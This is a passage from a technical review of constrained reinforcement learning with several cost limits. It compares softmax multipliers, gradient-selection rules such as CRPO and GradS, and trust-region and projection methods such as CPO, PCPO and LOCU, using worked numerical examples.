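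To test the softmax, Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps and trained for another 2.5 million. Without the softmax, the multiplier grew throughout the impossible phase, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. With the softmax, the multiplier and the critic's losses stayed bounded. Roy and colleagues attribute the divergence to ever larger policy steps. The moving target of a mixed critic is unlikely to have caused it, because the agents had separate critics for the reward and each cost.

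### How the softmax crowds out the reward

Because the weights add up to 1, every constraint takes weight from the reward. With all parameters at zero, including a_0, the reward's weight is

λ_0 = 1 / (m + 1).

This reward weight is 1/2 for one constraint, 1/6 for five and 1/21 for twenty. If a run instead divides by 1 + Σ_i λ_i and starts with all multipliers at zero, the initial reward weight is 1 for any number of constraints.

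Setting a_0 = log m corrects the starting point, since

λ_0 = m / (m + m) = 1/2.

It does not prevent crowding out later, because a_0 stays fixed while the z_i of violated constraints continue to rise. The following weights for the reward show the effect:

| | 1 constraint | 5 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All z_i = 0, a_0 = 0 | 50% | 17% | 4.8% |
| All z_i = 0, a_0 = log m | 50% | 50% | 50% |
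| One z_i = 5, the rest 0, a_0 = log m | 0.7% | 3.2% | 11% |
| All z_i = 5, a_0 = log m | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The head start is also short. Roy and colleagues update the z_i every 2,000 steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.03. Under a steady violation, z_i therefore rises by roughly 0.03 per update and by log 5 in about 54 updates, or 107,000 steps of a 10-million-step run.

Their formula also requires z_i ≥ 0, although their pseudocode omits this restriction. With a_0 = 0, the reward's weight could then never exceed its starting value of 1/(m + 1). Every constraint would always have at least as much weight as the reward, even when satisfied with plenty of room to spare, whereas complementary slackness requires a multiplier of zero in that case.

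### Five constraints and a success constraint

Tuning the penalties by hand was not a practical alternative. In the grid searches described in the first section, Roy and colleagues varied each penalty from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the reward. Only two pairs of penalties succeeded, 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, so even the ratio between the penalties differed by a factor of five. The search with three constraints found no successful combination and used about a billion steps, at 3 million steps per run.

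Roy and colleagues then trained agents with learned multipliers and the softmax. The agents had to reach a goal while limiting how often they looked away from the marker, left the ground, entered lava, exceeded the speed limit or ran low on energy. With any one of these constraints alone, the agent met the limit and learned to reach the goal within 3 million steps. With all five, it met the limits but had not learned to reach the goal after 10 million steps.

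One reason Roy and colleagues give is that the softmax gives the reward very little weight while the agent is still looking for a policy that satisfies the constraints. Another is that the agent settles into a trivial behaviour that satisfies every constraint and can hardly leave it without violating some.

To fix this, they added a success constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Failing the task now counted as a violation and increased the success constraint's own multiplier, λ_s. The agent learned to reach the goal and satisfy all five constraints.

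Reaching the goal is a rare event early in training, so the success constraint alone provides little guidance. Roy and colleagues therefore also tried a *bootstrap constraint*, which lends its multiplier to the ordinary reward. The reward's weight becomes

max(λ_0, λ_s).

Suppose z_s has risen to 3 while a_0 and the other five parameters are at zero. The reward would normally have a weight of 0.04, but the bootstrap constraint raises it to 0.77. The agent can then learn from the small rewards for moving towards the goal. In experiments, it improved much faster than with the success constraint alone. The method also worked when TD3 replaced soft actor-critic (SAC) as the underlying learning algorithm.

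The last test used OpenWorld, a large map with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent had to reach the goal in at least 80% of episodes and satisfy four constraints, including a limit of 0.1% of steps in lava. It did so within 50 million training steps. This shows that indicator costs, the softmax and the bootstrap constraint can work together on a larger task, but no comparison run left out any of them. The five-constraint experiments also all used the softmax, so they do not show whether an agent that divides by 1 + Σ_i λ_i would have needed a success constraint.

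A success constraint can also make the limits incompatible if its target is too high. Girgis and colleagues, who use the same softmax, warn that one infeasible constraint can completely stall progress on others. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further than a success constraint by setting the reward to zero and expressing the whole task as constraints. The constraints then have no reward to crowd out, but nothing encourages the policy to improve once it satisfies them all.

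### When the cap is too low

A cap on the multipliers can prevent the agent from satisfying a demanding constraint. Suppose the reward has a fixed weight of 1 and the correct collision multiplier is 3 parcels per collision, but the algorithm caps it at 2. The robot then gains from every extra collision that brings more than 2 parcels, so its collisions stay above the limit however long training continues. A cap on the sum of the multipliers causes the same problem when the correct multipliers are each moderate but add up to more than the cap.

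Theoretical work shows how much room a cap needs. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) bases its cap for a single constraint on the bound

λ⋆ ≤ 1 / ((1 − γ) φ),

where φ is the Slater margin. With γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.05, this gives 2,000, which is safe but too large to prevent violent policy updates by itself.

For several constraints with a cap B on the sum of the multipliers, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* bounds each violation by

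ξ / (B − Σ_i λ_i⋆),

where ξ is the remaining optimisation error and the λ_i⋆ belong to the problem with the limits used in training. If the optimal multipliers add up to 60, a cap of 120 bounds each violation by ξ/60, while a cap of 61 bounds it only by ξ. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) similarly assumes a penalty constant of at least twice the optimal multiplier in its bound on violations.

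The softmax caps a constraint's weight relative to any term outside the weighted sum, but not relative to the reward, because λ_0 can shrink towards zero. Such outside terms include SAC's entropy bonus, which favours random actions, and the penalty Girgis and colleagues add for moving away from the original model. Once a constraint's weight is close to 1, it can barely increase relative to these terms, whereas an unbounded multiplier could keep growing. A limit that requires very precise actions or a large change from the original model may therefore remain violated. Dividing only the reward and cost terms by 1 + Σ_i λ_i has the same effect. Multiplying the outside terms by the reward's weight would restore the original balance.

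## Choosing which constraint gradients to follow

Normalisation and caps change a constraint's weight, but every constraint with a positive multiplier still affects every policy step. Other methods use only some of the constraints at each step, so that duplicates do not add up and opposing constraints do not cancel out.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods with a single formula. The policy's parameters move along

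∇J_R − Σ_i w_i λ_i ∇J_i,

where the weights w_i ≥ 0 can change from step to step. The algorithm learns the multipliers λ_i as before, and w_i decides how much of each constraint's pressure reaches the policy.

| Rule | Weights in one policy step |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | w_i = 1 for every constraint |
| Random choice | w_i = 1 for one constraint drawn from all m, and 0 for the rest |
| Most violated | w_i = 1 for the constraint with the largest J_i − d_i, and 0 for the rest |
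| Gradient shaping (GradS) | w_i = k/m for one constraint drawn from a filtered set of k, and 0 for the rest |

Equal weights give the ordinary Lagrangian method. Choosing one of the m constraints at random gives each an average weight of 1/m, so the multipliers have to grow m times as large to have the same average effect on the policy update. Under dual ascent, this growth requires m times as much accumulated violation. The most-violated rule compares raw violations, so an excess of 3,000 joules outranks an excess of five collisions unless the engineer normalises the costs first.

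### CRPO: switching without multipliers

Yao and colleagues label random choice "CRPO", but the older algorithm of that name (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) works differently. It uses no multipliers. At each iteration it estimates every cost. If each J_i is at most d_i plus a tolerance, it takes one step to raise the return. Otherwise it picks any cost that exceeds its limit by more than the tolerance and takes one step to lower it, ignoring the reward.

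The Lagrangian variant follows the reward gradient at every step, and it may sample a constraint that the policy already satisfies by a margin. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the modification in a footnote. Because of this change, their results for the variant are weak evidence about the original.

In the original CRPO, the frequency of cost steps determines how much weight a constraint gets, as a multiplier would. With plain gradient steps and one binding limit, a correct multiplier of 0.3 corresponds to about three cost steps for every ten reward steps. Xu and colleagues argue that switching between the two kinds of step lets the algorithm stop acting on a satisfied constraint much sooner than a multiplier can. In the earlier recharging example, dual ascent needed 2,000 updates to bring an inflated multiplier back down, whereas CRPO would return to reward steps as soon as the measured rate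 of flat batteries fell within the tolerance.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the loss of return and the constraint violations both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T policy updates. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² policy updates. Each update needs about T critic iterations, so the total is about 1/ε⁴ critic iterations. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. Each of these policies meets every limit to within the tolerance and the estimation error, whereas a single policy from a primal-dual average may violate a limit badly. The guarantee on return holds only on average over the draw.

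Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints and ten runs. With CRPO, the costs fell below their limits sooner than with a tuned primal-dual method and then stayed close to those limits. The primal-dual method eventually met the limits too, but it tended to enforce them too strongly or too weakly during training.

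The switch becomes harder to satisfy as the number of constraints, m, grows beyond two. Suppose every cost sits exactly at its limit and the tolerance equals one standard deviation of the measurement noise. A single constraint then passes the check 84% of the time, but ten constraints with independent errors all pass only 18% of the time, so most steps do not follow the reward gradient.

The effect of a shared tolerance also depends on each constraint's units. Xu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.5 in both tasks. For a robot with an energy limit of 0.10 kilowatt-hours, that tolerance would allow 0.60 kilowatt-hours, six times the limit. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the hard switch with a soft one that addresses conflicts between the reward and safety gradients.

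### How GradS selects a gradient

GradS tries to keep the randomness of random choice while filtering out constraints that overlap or conflict. It uses the cosine between cost gradients, a redundancy threshold κ and a conflict threshold σ (which has nothing to do with the singular values above). Each policy step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each cost and the cosine between every pair.
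2. Shuffle the constraints and put the first one into the candidate set.
3. Go through the others in order, adding a constraint only if its cosine with every member of the set lies between −σ and κ.
4. Draw one constraint at random from the k members of the set.
5. Multiply its gradient by its multiplier and by k/m, and use the result as the entire constraint term.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the relationships between constraints with a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. At the policy they consider, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, while lane keeping and minimum speed conflict. These relationships can change as the policy changes.

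Suppose the cosines are 0.8 between lane keeping and collision, −0.6 between lane keeping and minimum speed, and −0.2 between collision and minimum speed, with κ = 0.7 and σ = 0.5 (all invented). The result depends only on which constraint comes first in the shuffle:

| First in the shuffle | Probability | Candidate set | Scale k/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1/3 | Lane keeping | 1/3 |
| Collision or minimum speed | 2/3 | Collision and minimum speed | 2/3 |

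If lane keeping comes first, it excludes both of the others. If it comes later, the first constraint excludes it. The average weights are 1/9 for lane keeping and 2/9 for each of the others, compared with 1 each under equal weights. In general,

average w_i = (probability that constraint i enters the set) / m,

because the 1/k chance of being drawn cancels the k in the scale. A constraint that overlaps or conflicts with many others gets less weight, however badly the car violates it.

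### The case for dropping gradients

Yao and colleagues expect a simple average of all the gradients to lead to the optimal policy in principle, even when some constraints are redundant or conflicting. The problems they describe arise when an agent learns from its own exploration. Redundant constraints then exaggerate the pressure on the policy and make the agent too cautious. Conflicting constraints can keep it near its starting behaviour, because any move away meets a strong opposing gradient.

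For example, when two equally weighted gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the constraint term is zero and does not move the policy towards either limit. Drawing one gradient at random avoids this cancellation. The multipliers can also end it, but only after one has grown larger than the other.

They argue that each of the simpler rules handles only one of these problems. Following the most-violated constraint handles redundancy, since duplicates no longer add up, but it lacks the randomness to escape a local optimum. Choosing constraints at random explores well but can neglect a constraint when many others duplicate one another.

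With nine copies of a speed limit and one independent collision limit, random choice draws the collision limit only 10% of the time. GradS keeps one copy of the speed limit and draws the collision limit half the time. However, the scale of 2/10 keeps the collision limit's average weight at 1/10, so it gains no weight relative to the reward. GradS balances the two limits by reducing the speed limit's weight.

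In the paper's benchmarks, GradS on average earned more reward than equal weights and exceeded the limits less than random choice did.

GradS's handling of conflicting gradients is harder to justify when the gradients are not exactly opposed. Suppose two unit-length gradients have a cosine of −0.8 and equal multipliers. A small step against their sum lowers both costs, though slowly. If GradS drops the second gradient, a step that lowers the first cost by one unit raises the second by 0.8. Random selection restores the joint direction on average over many steps, but individual steps still raise one of the costs.

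### The convergence bound

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the constraint gradient that GradS passes to the policy. Let h be the policy step size, T the number of steps, C the maximum length of any cost gradient and L a bound on the curvature of the costs. Let N_R and N_C be the average numbers of redundant and conflicting gradients that GradS drops per step. If the updates follow only the constraint term, leaving out the reward, then the average squared length of the shaped gradient is at most

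(J_c(start) − J_c(best)) / (Th) + C² (N_R + N_C) + hC²L/2,

where J_c is the overall constraint objective. Longer training shrinks the first term, and a smaller step size shrinks the last (as long as Th still grows). The middle term stays. The theorem therefore guarantees at most that training reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and the neighbourhood grows with the number of dropped gradients.

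This neighbourhood can be too large to be informative. The theorem assumes that no cost gradient is longer than C. With multipliers of at most 1, the shaped gradient cannot be longer than C either, because k/m is at most 1. When GradS drops an average of one or more gradients per step, the middle term alone is at least C², so the bound adds nothing to the assumption. In the car example, the average is 4/3.

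Even a tight upper bound on the constraint gradient would not show that the costs are within their limits, since the gradient can be small when a limit is violated. At an optimum with a binding limit, the constraint gradient usually has to be nonzero to balance the reward gradient. Yao and colleagues interpret the extra terms as noise that helps the policy escape local optima, but the bound does not establish that either.

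The paper also assumes what it calls Slater's condition, but its formula requires only that some policy meet every limit. It doesn't require the positive margin needed for the first section's cap on the optimal multipliers.

### Reduced pressure

The k/m scale, which Yao and colleagues add for stability, has a large effect when many constraints overlap. With ten identical constraints, GradS keeps one and multiplies its gradient by 1/10. The linear model from the section on oscillation shows the consequences, again with a = α = 1 and dual ascent on all ten multipliers:

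| | Equal weights | Random choice or most violated | GradS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak violation | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Size of each half-swing relative to the last | 60% | 16% | No swings |
| Violation alone, summed over time | 0.25 | 1.2 | 10 |

GradS removes the oscillation, but total violation is 40 times as large as with equal weights. Its constraint term builds up 100 times more slowly, as if the dual learning rate had been divided by 100. Raising that rate tenfold would reproduce the behaviour of a single constraint. So when a comparison uses the same dual learning rate for all methods, part of any gain in reward may come from weaker enforcement rather than from a better choice of gradients.

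The pseudocode also does not check whether a constraint's multiplier is zero before drawing that constraint. In the example above, GradS draws the minimum-speed constraint in a third of all steps even if the car is fast enough for its multiplier to be zero. In that case, those steps follow only the reward gradient.

### Cosines and thresholds

The ordinary cosine between two cost gradients depends on how the network parameterizes the policy. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if an engineer rewrites the first parameter as three times a new one, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. GradS may then treat the constraints as redundant, although the available policies and their costs have not changed. A cosine based on how far the action probabilities move, as in natural policy gradients, would avoid this problem.

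*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) takes a related approach to conflicts between the reward and a single cost. It compares their gradients with respect to the action using g_iᵀΣg_j instead of g_iᵀg_j, where Σ is the policy's covariance matrix. A negative product indicates a conflict. For gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −2), the ordinary product is −1. If the policy's variance is 4 in the first action component and 1 in the second, the weighted product is 2, so the gradients no longer conflict. The paper applies this test to exploration and not to policy training, so it does not show how GradS would perform with a different metric.

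Noise also distorts the cosines. If two gradients are identical but each estimate contains an independent error with the same norm as the gradient, the measured cosine in a large network is typically about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss the redundancy.

The thresholds κ and σ need tuning along with the dual learning rate. If both exceed 1, GradS drops no gradients and chooses among them at random. If both are close to zero, it drops nearly every gradient that is not orthogonal, and the k/m scale weakens the remaining constraint pressure. A small change in a cosine near a threshold can also change the candidate set abruptly.

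The similarity test requires a separate gradient for each cost and a cosine for each pair of gradients, so 20 constraints require 20 gradients and 190 cosines per policy step. Yao and colleagues identify this computation as the method's limitation.

### Later work with several costs

Methods for handling gradient conflict often come from multi-task learning, where no task has a hard limit. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (2024)* tested a simple combination of one such method, CAGrad, with Lagrangian multipliers. The combination violated the second constraint on a four-legged robot. It met all the constraints on a two-legged robot but scored much worse on the objectives than the paper's own method.

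*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control (2025)* combines CRPO's switch with the rule of following the most-violated constraint, and applies both state by state. The policy gradient includes the task objective only in states where every constraint holds, and it penalises the largest constraint value with a weight ν. This improved performance in the paper's tests, although the conditions in the supporting theorem may not hold in practice. Choosing ν still involves a trade-off between safety and task performance.

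Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, merge the violations instead of selecting among them. Their constraints apply to each state, and the violations v_i at a state combine into

H = (1/ϑ) log(1 + Σ_i exp(ϑv_i)) − (1/ϑ) log(m + 1).

The parameter ϑ sets how strongly the largest violation dominates. With two violations of 0.5 and 0.3, their weights in the gradient of H are 0.88 and 0.12 at ϑ = 10, and 0.41 and 0.34 at ϑ = 1. The weights always add up to less than 1, so duplicate constraints cannot increase the total weight without limit, though they can still reduce the weight on other constraints.

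Satisfied constraints also lower H. At ϑ = 10, a single violation of 0.1 gives H = 0.062 on its own but 0.008 alongside 19 satisfied constraints. Hao and colleagues then turn H into an estimate of long-run risk and remove the parts of the task and risk gradients that oppose each other. They prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, each update made when the two gradients conflict increases the return and reduces the risk. But the method merges the constraints before it removes these conflicts, so opposing gradients from lane keeping and minimum speed may already have cancelled within the risk gradient.

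*LOCU (2026)* compresses redundant gradients into a smaller basis instead of drawing one at random. The name refers to Löwdin orthogonalisation, which replaces overlapping vectors with the closest set of perpendicular unit vectors. In a test with Cassie, a two-legged robot, each of six limits had two looser versions added, such as body tilts of 20 and 25 degrees alongside the original 15. These added constraints without changing which policies were allowed. With all 18 constraints, the robot kept its reward and met every limit at the end of training.

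By then an average of 4.9 constraints were active per update, and the basis had 2.8 dimensions. Screening for active constraints removed more of the 18 than compression did. Screening also avoids a problem GradS would have here, where a random draw could keep a loose limit the robot already meets and drop the tight one it violates. The test is milder than one with exact copies, because a looser limit can become inactive while the robot still violates the original.

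## Projection and trust-region updates

Most of the methods described so far carry multipliers over from one iteration to the next, so the constraint weights depend on past violations. This dependence causes both the lag and the windup. Trust-region methods instead compute new weights at every policy step, using only current costs and gradients.

### The local problem in CPO

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, on which most later methods of this kind build. Let g be the gradient of the return, b_i the gradient of cost i, and Δθ the change in the policy's parameters. CPO replaces the full problem with a local one:

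maximise gᵀΔθ

subject to J_i − d_i + b_iᵀΔθ ≤ 0 for every i = 1, …, m,

and ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ.

The first line is the predicted gain in return, the second keeps each predicted cost within its limit, and the third defines the trust region. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities. The expression ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ approximates the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action distributions differ.

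The network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual of this problem has only m + 1 unknowns: a multiplier λ_i for each cost and a multiplier ω for the trust region. CPO finds the values λ_i ≥ 0 and ω > 0 that minimise

(1/2ω) (g − Σ_i λ_i b_i)ᵀ F⁻¹ (g − Σ_i λ_i b_i) + ωδ − Σ_i λ_i (J_i − d_i),

and then takes the step

Δθ = (1/ω) F⁻¹ (g − Σ_i λ_i b_i).

Like the Lagrangian method, CPO updates the policy along the reward gradient minus weighted cost gradients. But CPO calculates the weights required for each update and discards them afterwards. In the recharging example, the battery limit's weight would be zero at the first update in which that limit did not restrict the step, so CPO would have no inflated multiplier to bring back down.

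Changing the unit of a cost doesn't change which steps satisfy the inequality either, because it rescales J_i, d_i and b_i by the same factor.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with dual ascent on simulated robots with one cost constraint, using equivalent trust-region updates for both. In the simplest tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at its limit. In a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, dual ascent roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The correct multiplier then rose faster than dual ascent could follow, and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its return.

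### When no step is feasible

Within the trust region, one step can lower cost i by at most √(2δ) · √(b_iᵀF⁻¹b_i). If the violation is larger than that, the local problem has no solution.

With several constraints, the problem can be infeasible even when a single step could repair any one violation on its own. Suppose F is the identity matrix, the trust region has radius 1, and two costs with unit-length gradients are each 0.5 above their limits. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.8, a step can lower either cost by 1, but it can lower both by at most 0.32 each, less than the 0.5 needed. The dual multipliers then grow without bound within a single update, much as they do over a long Lagrangian run when the limits are incompatible.

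In this case CPO ignores the reward and takes the largest step that lowers the cost:

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀF⁻¹b)) F⁻¹b.

This formula covers one constraint, the only case that Achiam and colleagues tested. When several constraints are violated, an implementation has to combine their gradients. The version of CPO tested in *LOCU* adds them. The sum again depends on the constraints' units, and opposing gradients can cancel.

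### Why violations still occur

A feasible local problem does not guarantee a safe policy, because its limits are only linear approximations. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the update, before the linear approximation, satisfies

J_i(new policy) ≤ d_i + √(2δ) γ ε_i / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_i is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_i = 0.1, the bound allows a cost up to 140 above the limit. Costs in the experiments stayed much closer to the limit.

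Linearising adds a further error. *LOCU* bounds this error by L_i δ, where L_i is the largest curvature of cost i relative to F. Halving δ halves the bound but slows training. In the *LOCU* experiments, on a task where the agent starts outside the limits, an agent with a smaller trust region took more updates to reach them and ended with a lower return.

As a safeguard, CPO uses a line search to shorten the proposed step until the new policy's estimated costs meet the limits. As a second safeguard, it can constrain an inflated cost, which in the experiments included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Constraining the inflated cost almost completely compensated for the approximation errors.

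Neither safeguard removes sampling noise, and because CPO has no memory of earlier batches, that noise directly affects the policy. Suppose the robot is exactly at its collision limit, but the latest batch shows one collision too many per episode. CPO plans a step that removes one collision per episode, so the true cost ends up one below the limit. If the limit binds and the linear approximation is accurate, measurement errors with a standard deviation of one collision give the true cost the same standard deviation.

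When constraints are duplicated, this noise makes CPO's updates more conservative. With ten collision counters that make independent errors, the highest reading determines the step, so the true cost averages about 1.5 collisions below the limit. Duplicates that would make dual ascent oscillate can therefore reduce CPO's return.

CPO did worse in later benchmarks than in its original experiments. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, cite evaluations, including the one by Ray and colleagues, in which CPO and similar methods often failed to enforce a limit in high-dimensional or partially observable tasks. They attribute this partly to the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that approximates F⁻¹g and F⁻¹b_i because inverting F directly takes too much computation. Their algorithm, KFCPO, approximates F layer by layer with small matrices that are easy to invert. But it also changes how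 the reward and cost gradients combine, so its results do not show how much of the problem comes from the conjugate gradient method.

### Projecting after the reward step

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) splits the update in two. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take a trust-region step Δθ₀ for the reward alone. If it breaks the cost limit, they move it to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised limit:

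Δθ = Δθ₀ − [max(0, J − d + bᵀΔθ₀) / (bᵀM⁻¹b)] M⁻¹b.

The matrix M determines how the projection measures distance. The projection minimises an approximate KL divergence when M = F, and the ordinary distance between parameters when M is the identity matrix. Each choice worked better than the other on some tasks. Like the ordinary cosine in GradS, the ordinary distance depends on how the network parameterises the policy.

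With a single linear limit whose gradient is nonzero, there is always a nearest point that satisfies the limit, so PCPO can always take a step, but that step may be too long. With M = F, the projection never lengthens the step if the current policy meets the limit. If the policy is far above its limit, the projected step can leave the trust region, where the linear approximation may no longer hold. Belouadah and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the update is simpler but enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

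PCPO can handle several constraints by projecting onto one after another, but the result then depends on the order. Suppose the policy has two parameters, x and y, F is the identity matrix, and the current policy is at the origin. The constraints are x ≤ 0 and −0.6x + 0.8y ≤ 0, and the reward step is (1, 1).

| Projection | Resulting step | x | −0.6x + 0.8y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 first | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.48 | 0 |
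| −0.6x + 0.8y ≤ 0 first | (0, 0.84) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both limits jointly | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Sequential projection moves away from the current policy, at the origin, and violates whichever limit it handled first. Joint projection correctly stays at the origin, because no step within both limits increases x + y, the predicted gain in return. The current policy is therefore already the best one in the local model.

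Repeating the two projections reduces the error. Each further round multiplies the remaining step by 0.36, the square of the cosine between the constraint gradients. If the cosine were −0.95, each round would remove only about 10% of the error.

Overlapping constraints cause the opposite problem. If the second limit is 0.6x + 0.8y ≤ 0, the cosine is 0.6 and the joint projection is still (0, 0). Projecting in sequence gives (−0.48, 0.36) or (0, −0.12), depending on the order. Both steps meet both limits, but each lowers the predicted return by 0.12. *LOCU* describes how sequential projections repeatedly remove part of the reward step when several constraints oppose the reward, which can make the update too conservative.

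### Near-parallel gradients

Handling all the limits jointly removes the order problem, but it means solving for all the multipliers at once. For the constraints that bind, the equations contain the matrix S with entries

S_ij = b_iᵀF⁻¹b_j.

If two gradients have length one and cosine similarity ρ, this matrix has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Their ratio, the condition number, indicates how much the solution can magnify errors. It is 199 for ρ = 0.99 and 1,999 for ρ = 0.999.

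For example, suppose the limits x ≤ −0.01 and 0.99x + 0.14y ≤ −0.01 both bind. The step is then almost exactly (−0.01, 0). If an error in the second cost changes its limit to −0.02, the step becomes (−0.01, −0.07). An error of 0.01 has moved the policy by 0.07, which exceeds the 0.045 radius of a trust region with δ = 0.001 and F equal to the identity. This amplification requires both limits to bind. If satisfying one limit already satisfies the other, a correct solver gives the redundant limit zero weight.

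Nearly opposite cost gradients are just as difficult. With a cosine of −0.99 between them, lowering both costs by 0.01 requires a step of at least 0.14, which is too large for the trust region, so it contains no feasible step.

Units also affect the condition number, even though they do not affect the exact solution. In the earlier example with collisions and kilowatt-hours, the gradients differ in length by a factor of 250, so the diagonal entries of S differ by a factor of 62,500. Rounding, solver tolerances and any constant added to stabilise S can then distort the weight of the constraint with the smaller gradient.

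*LOCU* reports a failure of this kind. In a task where Cassie had to reach goals under six constraints, the tilt and height costs started at roughly 30 times their limits. Their entries in the matrix were much larger than those for energy and contact with hazards. A quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear limits, then gave large weights to constraints it could barely correct and negligible weights to those that most needed correction. A different solver, Clarabel, flagged only two of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate on a similar full-dimensional problem, so the fault seems to lie mainly in the equations rather than the solver.

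### Combining the constraints in SDAC and FPMCO

The program that failed on Cassie came from SDAC, a method that Kim, Lee and Oh proposed in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023). SDAC addresses the gap CPO leaves when several constraints are violated at once. Its *gradient integration* uses a quadratic program to weight the constraint gradients, then combines them into one recovery step. In the earlier example with a cosine of −0.8, a suitable combination lowers both costs, whereas following either gradient alone raises the other cost.

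SDAC's critics also predict a distribution of future costs, and each limit applies to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.27 or 2.06 at the two risk levels used in the *LOCU* experiments. A robot that usually avoids crashing but occasionally crashes ten times in an episode can therefore break a limit that its average cost would meet.

SDAC's original version computes this standard deviation over all predictions in a batch, so two states with costs of 0 and 10 produce a standard deviation of 5 even if neither cost is uncertain. This made some runs unstable in the *LOCU* experiments, and computing the standard deviation separately for each state-action pair reduced the problem.

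Kim and colleagues report that gradient integration satisfied multiple constraints efficiently in locomotion tasks. They leave large numbers of constraints to future work because of the computation involved.

First-order methods reduce that computation by not using F. Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026) describes one such method, FPMCO, developed at Beijing Jiaotong University. FPMCO splits the multi-constraint problem into subproblems and uses a KL-divergence projection to satisfy each constraint set. In its developers' own benchmark, it earned higher rewards than other algorithms while satisfying several constraints.

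A KL projection can work without F. Suppose an agent picks each of two actions half the time, and their cost advantages are 1 and −1. To lower the average cost advantage from 0 to −0.46, one can multiply the first probability by e^(−0.5) and the second by e^(0.5), then rescale them to sum to 1. The new probabilities are 27% and 73%. Of all the policies that meet the new limit, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence.

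The order problem extends beyond F and linear limits. If a method applies KL projections one after another, a later projection can undo an earlier one unless the method repeats or coordinates them.

### How LOCU builds a common coordinate system

*LOCU* keeps the joint problem of CPO but rewrites it in coordinates that reduce the effect of overlapping gradients. It first computes the natural gradients F⁻¹g and F⁻¹b_i, and compares them using the Fisher inner product

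⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀFv.

This product measures overlap by the change in action probabilities, so unlike GradS, it does not depend on how the network parameterises the policy.

The algorithm next screens out constraints that cannot matter in this update. It drops constraint i if

d_i − J_i ≥ √(2δ) n_i,

where n_i is the length of the constraint's natural gradient. Suppose δ = 0.001 and the speeding constraint has n_i = 20. One step can then change the time spent speeding by at most 0.9 seconds in the linear model. A robot that speeds for four seconds under a limit of ten cannot reach the limit, so leaving out the constraint does not affect the solution.

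*LOCU* also drops constraints with n_i below a threshold, 0.01 by default, because dividing by a tiny length would be unstable. This second screening rule is riskier because n_i depends on the constraint's unit. An energy gradient of length 5 in watt-hours has length 0.005 in kilowatt-hours, and at that length the algorithm would drop the energy limit even while the robot violated it.

*LOCU* then groups constraints whose natural gradients have a cosine near 1 or −1. The coordinate system includes one direction per group, that of the constraint with the least slack relative to n_i. Unlike GradS, *LOCU* still enforces the other constraints in the group. It reduces computation by searching only combinations of these representative directions and the reward direction, which may exclude the best step. A group can also include constraints whose gradients are not similar to each other, because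 it contains everything connected by a chain of similar pairs. At a threshold of 0.95, neighbouring constraints in a chain can be 18 degrees apart, so the first and last of six can be almost perpendicular.

The next step is the Löwdin orthogonalisation of the remaining directions. If the columns of N are the natural gradients of the reward and the representatives, the new directions are the columns of

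E = N (NᵀFN)^(−1/2).

For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, this rotates each outwards by 18 degrees. The Gram–Schmidt method would leave the first vector in place and rotate the second by 37 degrees, so its result depends on their order. In the new coordinates, the trust region is a ball and every constraint is still a linear limit. The solver starts with the full reward step, adds the most violated limits one at a time, and removes any whose multiplier turns negative.

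In the *LOCU* experiments with noisy observations, Löwdin orthogonalisation, which treats the constraints symmetrically, generally did worse than Gram–Schmidt with the constraints in their original order, but it did better than Gram–Schmidt with a random or reversed order. The original order left most of the error on the loosest limits.

### Recovery from several violations

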